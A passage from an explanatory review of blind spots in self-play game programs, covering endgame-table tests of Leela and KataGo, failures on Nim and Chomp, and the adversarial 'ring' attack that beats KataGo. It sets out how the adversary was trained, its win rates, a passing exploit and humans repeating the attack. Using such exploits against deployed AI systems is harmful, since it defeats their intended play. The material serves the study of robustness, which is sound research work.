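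| 800 | 0 | 0.0012% | 0.0516% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 0.0004% | 0.0278% |

In the four-piece endgames, the strong network made 47,581 mistakes in 20.6 million positions without search and 89 with 1,600 passes. Training mattered as much as search. A network from early in the same run made mistakes in 10% of the four-piece positions without search and in 0.83% with 400 passes, which is still more than three times the strong network's rate without search. The increase from four pieces to five is harder to interpret, because Haque chose the five-piece endgame partly for its difficulty.

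Haque and colleagues sorted the positions by what they call decision depth to see where the mistakes cluster. For a won position, decision depth is the number of moves until checkmate, counting both sides' moves, when the winner forces mate as quickly as possible and the loser delays it as long as possible. For a drawn position, it is the longest such distance after a losing move. Without search, the network made the most mistakes at depths with few positions in the tables, even when checkmate was close. With 400 search passes, the mistakes at shallow depths disappeared and only some deeper ones remained.

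That looks like what one would expect from a loss that weights positions by frequency. But the evidence is indirect, because a depth with few positions in the tables may not be rare in self-play. Haque lists counting how often each depth occurs in the training games as future work.

Haque also traced some errors through the search. In one position, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Pushing White's pawn two squares wins, while moving the king to b3 only draws. The network's policy output gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability, but its value output rated the positions after both moves between 0.10 and 0.15, with the drawn one a little higher. With up to 1,600 passes, the search selected the king move. The win depends on a line in which both pawns become queens and White then wins Black's queen with a series of checks. After about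 2,200 passes, the search reached positions from that line, which the network rated above 0.99, and from 2,700 passes it selected the pawn move.

Search can replace a correct move with a wrong one. As the number of passes grows, the averaged values outweigh the policy, and if those values are wrong throughout the part of the tree being searched, the search follows them. In a five-piece position, the search ranked a winning move first for the first 36 passes. It then switched to moves that only draw, and took about 80,000 passes to settle on a winning move.

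### Later tests in chess and Go

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) extended the chess test to more endgames and compared Leela with Stockfish, the leading program of the older type, whose network is much smaller. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, compared with 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish. A search of up to 400 positions removed most of both programs' mistakes in the four groups of positions tested with search.

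Some of Leela's mistakes were again in exceptional positions. With king and queen against king and rook, nearly all the test positions were wins for the side to move, and only 5% were draws. Leela's network played the wrong move in 0.8% of the won positions and 4.6% of the drawn ones.

Go has no endgame tables, because the board fills up instead of emptying. But some Go endgames split into separate regions that don't affect one another, and a solver can analyse each region and combine the results. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KATAGO*, used such a solver to check KataGo's moves. They began with 22 published problems in which White, to move, wins by half a point, and with modified versions that their solver could handle. They also took positions from perfect games played out from the modified problems, and simplified versions of one problem, C.11. The figures are for KataGo's strong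 network:

| Test set | Positions | Correct moves, no search | Correct moves, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of C.11 | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Husna and Müller tested searches of up to 102,400 visits. More search raised the success rate at first, but then the rate began to fall. In one published problem only one move wins, and KataGo never found it. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a talk on this work, reports that KataGo put its chance of winning there at around 30–34%, even in a search of up to 200,000 visits, when the true figure is 100%. On a scale from −1 to +1, that is an error of more than 1.3.

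Husna and Müller observed that KataGo had not learned the relative values of similar-looking moves in long corridors, and that it often preferred a simple capture worth slightly less. These puzzles are decided by half a point and have an unusual structure, so they may well be rare in self-play, though nobody has measured how rare. KataGo's error rate on them also depends on whether moves or games are counted. With 100 visits, it chose a correct move in 98.3% of the positions from perfect games. When it played on from those positions against the solver, using 500 visits per move, it kept the win in only 90.8% of the games.

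### The choice of test positions

Value error and regret are averages over a set of test positions, so they depend heavily on which positions are chosen. In the Go table, the same KataGo network looks poor at these endgames in the first row and close to perfect in the last. Suppose a network is off by 0.02 on the positions that strong players reach and by 0.8 on all others. Its value error is 0.059 if the others make up 5% of the test set, and 0.41 if they make up half.

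For this reason, Boige and colleagues built two test sets for Connect Four, each with 1,500 positions. The first came from random play. Because random games tend to end early, they balanced this set by the number of moves already played and the number still to come. The second came from games in which the solver played itself with occasional random moves, which produces positions closer to those of real games. They used the random set for their main results and reported the second separately. They split the positions into six groups, from easy openings to easy endgames, and one-step learning had errors lower than or similar to AlphaZero's in every group. The choice of positions alone is therefore unlikely to explain its advantage, but the size of that advantage applies only to these sets.

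Error rates also depend on less visible choices, such as which positions are tested. Haque and colleagues left out positions in which every move leads to the same result. This is reasonable, since no mistake is possible there, but including them would have lowered every error rate. With king and pawn against king and pawn, the strong network they tested made mistakes in 0.44% of 4.7 million positions without search, while the Leela network that Sadmine and colleagues tested did so in 1.7% of 570,000. The later test used a different version of Leela, set to a lower rating, and a different selection of positions, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean that Leela had become worse. Small samples add uncertainty too. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) reports that plain AlphaZero matched a solver on 33 of 56 Connect Four positions, a rate with a standard error of almost 7 percentage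 points.

None of these sets is weighted by how easily an opponent could force each position, which is what matters for a blind spot. Random play rarely follows a long sequence of exact moves, and near-perfect play avoids any sequence that begins with a mistake, so both can miss blind spots. The set of all legal positions includes them, but errors on a few thousand positions barely change an average over millions.

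Playing full games against a solver is a better test for blind spots, because the opponent's moves then affect which positions arise. But a solver chooses moves that are best against perfect play, without accounting for the agent's weaknesses. In a drawn position, it will never make a move that loses against correct play, even if this particular agent would respond wrongly and lose. The agent can therefore have an error rate of zero against the solver and still lose to a weaker player who makes that move.

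## Rules that self-play fails to learn: Nim and Chomp

Blind spots can come from rare positions, but a network can also train on many positions of the same kind without learning the rule that decides who wins. The clearest examples come from impartial games, in which both players always have the same moves available. Chess is not impartial, because White can move only the white pieces. In Nim, the standard impartial game, a short calculation gives the true value of any position, so researchers can check a program without a large solver.

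### The solution of Nim

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing one or more counters from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

Charles Bouton published a complete solution in 1901. One writes the heap sizes in binary and counts the ones in each column. The nim-sum has a 0 under every column with an even number of ones and a 1 under every column with an odd number. If the nim-sum is zero, the player to move loses against perfect play. Otherwise, that player can win. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

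| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The player to move can win by making the twos column even and leaving the other columns unchanged. Reducing the heap of 3 to 1 does this, and none of the other 11 legal moves wins. The opponent then has to change one heap, which changes at least one binary digit and makes some column odd. The winning player can always respond by making every column even again. The empty board has only even columns, so the player who keeps restoring them takes the last counter.

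The position after the winning move, with heaps of 1, 4 and 5, is lost for the player to move. Adding one counter to any heap, or removing one, turns it into a win. The same is true of every lost position in Nim.

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, argue that AlphaZero's method fails on Nim. Neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs. That usually works in chess and Go, where even a partly covered board gives some idea of who is ahead. In Nim, covering a few counters typically removes all information about the winner. If every heap has at most one counter, for example, the player to move wins exactly when the number of counters is odd, so hiding one heap makes predicting the winner a 50–50 guess. AlphaZero can improve on rough early estimates only if they are right somewhat more often than chance.

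### Five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis built a version of AlphaZero for Nim and trained it on boards of five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the six-heap board added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap board also added a heap of 13. The network was an LSTM, which reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of earlier symbols. It received each board as a string, with a 1 for each remaining counter, a 0 for each removed counter and a −1 between heaps. The program played 100 games against itself in each round of training, and the seven-heap run took about 200 hours.

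Zhou and Riis counted a value estimate as correct if it was positive for a won position and negative for a lost one. They tested all positions of the smallest board and 10,000 random positions from each larger board. The last column, calculated from the nim-sum rule, gives the score a network would get by rating every position as won.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Search passes per move | Value accuracy | Always "won" |
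|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | about 50% | 93.6% |

The policy output declined in the same way. With five heaps, its highest-probability move was a winning move far more often than a random move was, but with seven heaps it was a winning move no more often than a random one.

Compared with the last column, the 90% value accuracy on five heaps is no better than a constant answer, although the network did recognise some lost positions. On the larger boards, the network did much worse than a constant answer, unless Zhou and Riis balanced their samples between won and lost positions. One likely reason is that neither side could find winning moves in self-play. Each side then wins about half the games from most positions, so the value estimates settle near zero and their signs are almost arbitrary.

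The programs nevertheless became better at beating their own earlier versions. Zhou and Riis gave each new version an Elo rating, calculated from the results of its games against earlier ones. The ratings rose on all three boards, and with seven heaps they levelled off only after about 420 rounds.

Errors can appear abruptly between similar positions. In the starting position with five heaps, the trained network gave a probability of 97.9% to the winning move, which removes the whole heap of 9. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move takes seven counters from the heap of 9, but the network gave 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. Its value output correctly rated the position after that move as bad, but the program still did not choose the winning move after 4 million search passes.

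A policy can do less harm when it spreads probability over several moves than when it strongly favours one. In a six-heap Nim position, the four moves the policy rated most likely all lost, but none had a dominant share of the probability. The value output was correct for most of the next positions, and the search chose a winning move.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position. An expert plays the best move in every position that legal play can reach. A champion may be able to steer games towards positions it knows, so it need not be an expert.

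Their example is a board with one heap of 2 and many heaps of 1. With an even number of heaps of 1, the first player wins by taking the whole heap of 2. With an odd number, the winning move is to take one counter from it. After either move every heap has at most one counter, so each later move removes one counter and the choice of heap makes no difference. A program that always starts from the same board needs to memorise only one opening move. But if some heaps of 1 are removed while the heap of 2 remains, the program has to determine whether the number left is odd or even. With 15 heaps of 1, the program became a champion after 200 rounds of training but was still not an expert after thousands of rounds.

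In this example, self-play does little to reward learning the general rule, because a winning player's first move makes the rule unnecessary. An opponent can also do little to exploit this gap in the program's knowledge, since a true champion never loses from a starting position where it can force a win. Zhou and Riis suspect that in some games only an expert can be a champion, because the winning side can't control which positions arise, but they don't prove this. Their rating is also a much weaker test than their definition of a champion, because it covers only opponents from the same training run.

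Queen Mary University of London's *Søren Riis and Bei Zhou show AI's game-playing still has flaws* (2026) announced that the journal *Machine Learning* had published a revised version. The revision proposes the distinction as a standard way to evaluate programs. It also describes the failure on seven heaps as a circle in which a nearly uniform policy gives the search no guidance, the search therefore produces poor training targets, and the policy stays nearly uniform.

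### Chomp and Connect Four

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Brent Kong, Tejas Ram and Tony Yue Yu looked for the same gap between strong and perfect play in Chomp and Connect Four. Chomp is an impartial game on a rectangular grid. On each turn, a player picks a remaining square and removes it along with every square below it, to its right, or both. The player who has to take the top left square loses.

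Any position in an impartial game is equivalent to a single Nim heap, whose size is called the position's Grundy number. One calculates these numbers by working backwards from the end of the game, giving each position the smallest non-negative whole number that no position reachable in one move has. If a position's Grundy number is 0, the player to move loses against perfect play. Chomp has no known simple formula like the nim-sum, so Kong, Ram and Yu used a solver that computes the Grundy numbers position by position.

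Chomp has a simple winning plan on square boards. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the top left corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other line. AlphaZero followed this plan in the recorded 9×9 and 10×10 games. The plan does not work on 9×10 and 10×11 boards. Only two of the 90 possible first moves win on the smaller board and one of 110 on the larger, and AlphaZero missed them in all 120 test games.

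The researchers also trained a version with help from the solver. For training positions that the solver could label, they added an extra term to the loss,

l_aux = −Σ_a q(a) · log p(a)

where p(a) is the network's probability for move a, and q puts almost all its weight on the solver's best moves. The search, the rules for self-play and the value target stayed the same. The table shows how often each version chose one of the solver's best moves. Each whole-game figure comes from 60 self-play games by three separately trained networks, and the Chomp figures leave out positions where every move loses.

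| | Plain, whole games | Plain, random positions | With solver labels, whole games | With solver labels, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10 | 61% | 17 of 34 | 95% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11 | 47% | 14 of 35 | 100% | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | 79% | 33 of 56 | 85% | 43 of 56 |

The whole-game averages for plain AlphaZero mix poor openings with good endings. In one game on a 10×11 board, the first three moves were all wrong, but after that each player found a winning move whenever there was one. By then the board was small enough that search and experience from training were sufficient.

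When trained on solver labels, the 10×11 program played 60 games without a mistake but erred in six of the 35 random positions. It was a champion rather than an expert, having learned the positions that arise in its own good play better than the rest of the game.

The samples of random positions are small. Plain AlphaZero's rates on the Chomp positions have standard errors of 8 to 9 percentage points, so the difference between 50% on one board and 40% on the other could be chance. The improvement from solver labels in Chomp is too large to be chance. In Connect Four, the improvement is about two standard errors if one treats the two samples as independent.

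The Connect Four rates also use a strict standard. The solver ranks the fastest move highest among wins and the slowest highest among defeats, so a move that wins more slowly counts as a mismatch even though the game is still won. The rates therefore can't be compared with the regret and error rates that Boige and colleagues measured. On average, plain AlphaZero's first mismatch came at about the second move of the game, and solver labels delayed it to about the sixth.

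### Missing data or missing representation

These failures may have occurred either because self-play supplied too few of the relevant positions or because the network could not learn the right rule from the positions it had. Training a network without self-play, on plenty of positions labeled with correct answers, can separate the two explanations.

Zhou and Riis did this with Nim positions in which every heap has 0, 1 or 2 counters. The winning move then depends only on whether the number of one-counter heaps and the number of two-counter heaps are each odd or even. If both are odd, for instance, taking one counter from a heap of 2 wins. The network had to output the right type of move. Nine heaps allow only 19,683 positions, and training used 12.8 million labelled examples, so the typical position appeared in training hundreds of times. Missing data therefore cannot explain why the network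 still did no better than guessing on nine heaps, or why no network in the experiment exceeded 80% on seven or eight.

However, the same type of network can represent a closely related rule. Zhou and Riis trained an LSTM to tell whether a string of 20 binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. It learned to do this perfectly and also worked on longer strings. When trained on 80 digits, networks took much longer to learn and failed completely at some settings. Those that succeeded stayed at chance for a long time and then improved suddenly. The rule thus seems hard to find by small adjustments, since a partly correct version earns almost no reward. The nine-heap networks trained for a tenth as many steps as those in the odd-or-even test, so longer training might have helped them.

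In *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, Riis (2024) proved that networks of fixed depth and precision whose size grows only moderately with the input cannot compute the odd-or-even rule for inputs of every length. This result concerns arbitrarily large boards; a big enough network can still store the answer to every position with seven heaps.

Riis proposes showing the network earlier positions as well as the current one. Suppose a player has just left heaps of 1, 4 and 5, where every binary column is even, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4. This changes only the ones column, so the player can work out from that change alone, without checking all the heaps, that the reply is to take the single counter. The shortcut works only if the previous position had a nim-sum of zero. In a demonstration on Queen Mary University of London's *NIM* page, a network given only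 the current position tends to stay near chance, while one also given the previous position can learn the local rule.

The remedy did not carry over to Chomp, where one move can shorten many rows at once. Kong, Ram and Yu gave their network the last three positions, but it did no better than plain AlphaZero, matching the solver on 48% of moves on the 9×10 board and 46% on the 10×11 board.

In Kong, Ram and Yu's Chomp experiment, adding solver labels made a network of the same design play much better than plain self-play had. This suggests that the original network did not fail because it was unable to represent good play. But the labels also changed which games the program played, and so which positions it trained on. Kong, Ram and Yu acknowledge that their results support a weak training signal as the cause but do not isolate it. Their runs were also short, with 7,000 self-play games for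 each Chomp network and 14,000 for Connect Four, far fewer than in KataGo's main run.

More games of the same quality would not remove errors that come from misleading self-play results, as in the earlier sacrifice example. In plain AlphaZero's Connect Four test games, the player to move won from 117 of the 814 positions that the solver rated as lost, because the opponent failed to exploit the advantage. In Chomp this happened in only 3% to 4% of lost positions. The Chomp figure leaves out players who lost from won positions, as the first player did in the 10×11 game that began with three wrong moves.

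### How unusual these games are

Impartial games may be a poor guide to chess and Go, because in most games a small change to a position rarely reverses its value. Zhou and Riis largely accept this. They say that the correct evaluation changes abruptly almost everywhere in Nim, but only at some points in chess and Go, which search can usually handle.

One chess position contains a small Nim-like problem. Neither side wants to move on the right of the board, so the game depends on who runs out of spare pawn moves on the left. Leela Chess Zero's policy gave a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. Its value output rated the position after the winning move highly, and the search switched to that move after looking at a few positions. Chess has many situations in which a player needs to lose a turn or would prefer not to move, but strong programs seldom struggle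 with them because there are few spare moves to count.

Other methods might do better on Nim, since Zhou and Riis did not test newer variants of AlphaZero's search or other network designs within self-play. In Go, a group of stones may survive or die depending on the exact number of empty points next to it, and one explanation for a well-known error of Go programs is that their networks count these points only locally. Search helps less when a count is too long to work out move by move.

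## The encircled-group error in Go programs

The best-documented blind spot of self-play programs is in Go, where strong programs can rate a large ring-shaped group of stones as safe when the opponent is about to capture it. The capture usually decides the game, and people who would otherwise have no chance against these programs have learned to win this way.

### Liberties, capture and living groups

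In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19×19. Stones of the same colour that are adjacent along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two stones side by side there have six. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones. Under the rules that programs usually play by, a player scores one point for every intersection their stones occupy or surround.

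A group is alive, or permanently safe, if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent can't capture it because a stone played in one eye would have no liberties, and the group would still have the other eye as a liberty. A group without two eyes can sometimes survive by capturing one of the enemy groups around it. When two groups try to capture each other, the one with more liberties usually wins, so a small miscount can turn a win into a loss.

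In the encircled-group error, the program's stones form a closed loop around some of the opponent's stones, while more of the opponent's stones surround the loop from outside. The loop lacks two eyes and is running out of liberties, but the program's value function rates it as safe, so the program plays elsewhere until the opponent fills the last liberty.

### An opponent that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

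Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, exposed the error by training a second program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The copy used the strongest KataGo network at the time. The adversary won as follows:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
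| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that this network plays better than any human from about 128 visits per move. At ten million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. The last two win rates have standard errors of 5 to 6 percentage points, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the fall from 97.3% is too large to be. The researchers ran 1,024 search threads in parallel to finish the longest searches in a reasonable time. This tends to weaken a search with a given number of visits, so 72% may slightly overstate how well the attack works at that search size.

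The adversary had a much smaller network than KataGo and used only 600 visits per move. Looking further ahead did not help it. Its training took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the minimum that Wang and colleagues estimate for KataGo. It played about a million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's number. Its share of computing is higher than its share of games because the later games were against a KataGo that searched deeply. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computing, won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

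Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. Because these results are non-transitive, the adversary cannot simply be the better player. The game records on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also show how one-sided its skill is. Of ten sample games at 4,096 visits, it won eight by margins of 47.5 to 133.5 points and lost the other two by more than 150, on a board with 361 points.

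For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its winning chances at above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. In one game it swung back and forth between moves 248 and 272 before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates changed more slowly and were less extreme, but they are not necessarily closer to the true value, because the adversary learned to predict results against this particular KataGo and its estimates therefore allow for KataGo's mistakes.

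An earlier adversary from the same project relied on passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass in turn, and the computer rules then score the board as it stands. The adversary secured one corner and left stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed as well, and the area counted for neither side. The adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's.

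Human players would normally agree that the leftover stones were dead and remove them before scoring. But KataGo had trained under rules that score the board as it stands, and Wang and colleagues had switched off its options for more human-like play, so passing was a real mistake. The passing trick still matters less than the ring attack because it works only against an opponent with almost no search. Against KataGo with eight visits, the adversary won 88% of games when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, and 15% with its ordinary method, which takes less computation. With a hand-written rule against passing too early, KataGo won all 1,000 test games.

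Wang and colleagues trained the ring adversary against a version of KataGo with this rule, but the results in the table are for KataGo without it. Another adversary learned to exploit the rule and win by setting up positions where the best move is to pass.

### Why search did not repair the error

Search can correct a value function's error only if it examines the right moves and reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. Encircled groups can interfere with both.

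The search rule described earlier picks the move with the highest

V + α · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

where V is the move's average value, P its probability, N its visits and N_total the visits to all moves. The exploration constant α, which was 1.1 in the earlier example, sets how strongly the search favours moves it has visited little. When it is the opponent's turn in the tree, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side.

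An unvisited move has no average value, so KataGo assigns it the average value of the current position minus β times the square root of the total probability of the moves already visited. If β is 0.2 and the visited moves have almost all the probability, the new move starts about 0.2 below the favourite. On the scale from −1 to +1, that is equivalent to ten percentage points of winning chance.

Now let α be 1 and the new move's probability 0.001. The favourite has received nearly all the visits, so its own exploration bonus is close to zero. The new move gets its first visit when its bonus makes up for the assumed disadvantage:

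0.001 · √N_total > 0.2

This requires √N_total to exceed 200, which takes about 40,000 visits. At 4,096 visits the bonus is only 0.064, and the search never examines the move.

Each further visit takes more search, because the bonus is divided by 1 + N. If the network keeps rating the move 0.2 below the favourite, the move gets its nth visit after about 40,000 · n² visits in total. Its second visit comes at about 160,000, and it gets only 15 visits in a search of ten million. If the refutation needs a second move of the same kind, the position after the first must receive about 40,000 visits before the search tries the second. By this formula, that would take about 64 trillion visits in total.

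These figures are invented, and the rule does not always give unlikely moves so few visits. If a move looks as good as the favourite on its first visit, the values cancel out and the search divides further visits roughly in proportion to P. This can easily happen in an encircled-group position, where the network rates nearly every move as winning. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, a discussion on the forum of the Go server OGS, one participant analysed a position from an attack game and found that every move on the board received at least 50 of the first 10,000 visits. In such a position, the search spreads its visits too thinly to follow many lines to the capture.

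Fifty visits also help little if they all end in positions that the same network misjudges, as in the earlier example of the sacrifice. The network's estimate is likely to be wrong while the ring is on the board, so only lines that continue through the capture, or very close to it, supply a correct value. Suppose 990 of 1,000 visits to a move stop before the capture, with a value of 0.98 each, while ten reach it and return −1. The average is still 0.96, equivalent to a 98% chance of winning.

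Once the search finds a line that captures the group, the selection rule favours that line at the opponent's turns, so it receives more visits. Search can therefore detect the danger when the capture is near, though by then it may be too late to save the group. This fits KataGo's late collapses in confidence. Wang and colleagues also found that KataGo evaluated the decisive positions better with more visits.

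A participant in the OGS discussion argued that the network does not have to judge every such position correctly, because search can correct the remaining errors once the network has learned roughly the right concept. On this view, more search works well against scattered errors but poorly against an error that affects a whole family of positions in the same way.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's first strong Go program, is an earlier example of a program that corrected its estimate late. It beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, but Lee won the fourth game with an unexpected move in the centre, move 78. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79, when its value network gave it about a 70% chance of winning, and that this estimate fell sharply only around move 87. DeepMind also reported that AlphaGo had put the probability of a human playing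 Lee's move at about one in 10,000. With the same constants as before, the search would first visit a move with that probability after about 4 million visits.

The calculation applies only loosely to AlphaGo, which combined its value network with fast simulated games. AlphaGo also learned its first policy from human games, so it did not learn from self-play alone. Lee won only one game this way, whereas the ring attack works repeatedly.

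### The same error in other programs

Wang and colleagues tested the adversary, without retraining it, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Both programs follow AlphaZero's general method, but separate teams built and trained them. The adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so it planned for moves that the other programs didn't play.

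The two rates are low compared with 97.3%, but they are very high for such a weak player. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated D points below an opponent should score

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A player 2,000 Elo points weaker than its opponent should win about one game in 100,000. A score of 3.5% corresponds to a gap of only about 580 points, and 6.1% to about 475. An adversary that loses to amateurs cannot be that close to a superhuman program in general strength, so a shared weakness is a much better explanation for its scores.

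People have used the attack against other programs more successfully than the adversary did. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of Wang's co-authors, learned it from the adversary's game records and used it without a computer's help. On the Go server KGS, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot run by outsiders. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone, and beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Others then repeated the attack against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt.

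Turning the error into a win takes some skill. One participant in *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* got KataGo to abandon a large group but still lost, because the group wasn't big enough to make up for the rest of the game. Another beat a KataGo bot that used 50 visits per move, but that is well below the superhuman level, so this win is weaker evidence about KataGo's robustness than Pelrine's games are.

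KataGo's developer, David Wu, knew about the misjudgement before anyone trained the adversary. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Wu recalls that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, as far as he remembers, MiniGo all misjudged such groups in the same way when he tested them around 2020 or 2021. He also expects the programs to differ in how easily an opponent can lead them into a ring, because they prefer different moves. That difference and the adversary's reliance on KataGo's predicted replies could partly explain the gap between its results against KataGo and its results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo.

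The earlier tests show why we cannot judge how badly a program can lose from misjudged positions alone. Anyone can set up a ring on the board and check the program's estimate in seconds, but an opponent who wants to exploit the error in a game must get the program to build the ring while controlling only half the moves. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had done this before their project, although many professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019.

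The attack also worked on some of KataGo's older networks. Wang and colleagues found that, when KataGo played without search, the attack transferred well to a network from about a quarter of the way through training. It did not transfer well to a very early and much smaller network, and an attack that had worked on that early network did poorly against the later ones. Training therefore removed some of KataGo's weaknesses, but the one that the ring attack uses remained through the last three quarters of the run.

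### Counting liberties around a ring

According to Wu, the error occurs because these networks learned to count liberties locally, with a method that works for most groups but fails on rings. The networks are convolutional, so each layer updates a point on the board using only that point and its immediate neighbours. Information about a distant liberty therefore moves only one step towards a stone per layer.

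A network could count liberties by carrying running totals along a group. Each stone's eastward total would be its western neighbour's total plus any liberties next to the stone itself. A second total would run west in the same way. On a straight line of stones, every stone gets the correct count by adding its own liberties to the totals arriving from the two sides. Branching groups need totals in more directions, but the method still works because only one path connects any two stones.

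Suppose a ring of 12 stones has three liberties in all, and one of the stones touches none of them. Liberty totals travel around the ring in both directions. After 11 layers, the clockwise and anticlockwise totals reaching that stone have each passed all the other stones and counted the same three liberties, so the stone's count is six. After another 12 layers, both totals have gone round once more and the count is 12, which makes the group look far safer than it is.

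To avoid this, the network would have to track which stones it had already counted, which is harder to learn and takes up more of its capacity. Wu guesses that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise in fewer than one game in a thousand. The local count would then be right in more than 99.9% of games, and replacing it would reduce the training loss very little. On this account, the blind spot arises because the wrong rule is easier to learn and self-play produces too few positions in which the two rules disagree.

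An inflated liberty count would also explain mistakes KataGo makes when the adversary has the ring. A participant in the OGS discussion noticed that in these positions KataGo sometimes started a complicated fight or played elsewhere instead of simply capturing the ring. If the network overcounts the ring's liberties, it will miss the capture.

The best evidence for the explanation comes from small changes to positions. KataGo's network predicts who will own each point of the board at the end of the game, which shows whether it predicts that a group will survive. Wu edited many positions by adding or removing connections, eyes and liberties. The large mistakes appeared when an added connection closed a ring, but not when a group merely surrounded other stones without linking back to itself. In older experiments with shallower networks, Wu also saw that information about a group's eyes spread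 only part of the way along the group, and that beyond that point the network no longer predicted that the stones were safe.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differ by a single stone, which closes the ring in one of them. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels differed strongly. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. These findings show where the network begins to treat rings differently, but not what it calculates there, so they do not confirm that the network adds up liberties as Wu describes.

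RobertJasiek, who started the forum thread about Pelrine's games, asked how anyone could know what a network had generalised without examining its internals. Wu agreed that the explanation was "definitely" not proven. He thinks it is probably right in outline, based on the edited positions and what researchers know about similar image networks, but no one has worked out the mechanism in detail.

Researchers later trained a Go program on a transformer, a network design that can combine information from distant points in one layer, and it was also vulnerable to ring attacks. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, this rules out convolutional networks as the root cause. A transformer might still learn a faulty shortcut for counting, since it too would see few rings in self-play. The result therefore counts against Wu's point about convolution more than his point about rare positions.

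### KataGo's networks in 2026

It is unclear how well KataGo's current networks handle encircled groups. Since December 2022, a small share of its self-play games has started from ring positions. By May 2023, this training had largely defeated the original adversary. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a network trained this way won 94.1% of 2,000 games against it without search. But new versions of the attack succeeded. *Beyond the Board*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a network trained against a series of attackers. A new attacker still beat it in 42% of games at 65,536 visits per move.

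KataGo has changed considerably since then. Its training site announced a strong new network in March 2026 and a larger one in April, which has also begun to generate self-play games. The project later released transformer-based networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that these networks misread complicated fights less often. Neither page mentions encircled groups, and there appears to be no published test of any 2026 network on them. KataGo had already grown stronger for years without losing the error, so greater strength is weak evidence that the error is gone.

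In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, beat KataGo 2–1 in an official match. The reports describe an ordinary handicap win rather than another attack on a blind spot. Shin had a two-stone handicap, so Black had two stones on the board before White's first move. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, values this handicap at about 17 points. The time limits also favoured Shin, who had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

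Shin lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points after 299 moves. In the second game Shin played the "flying dagger", a long, complicated opening sequence that had once been a known weakness of Go programs. According to the same report, however, Shin chose it to settle a large part of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo fought back in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that the game had seemed lost at one point. Shin then kept the remaining lead with an accurate endgame.

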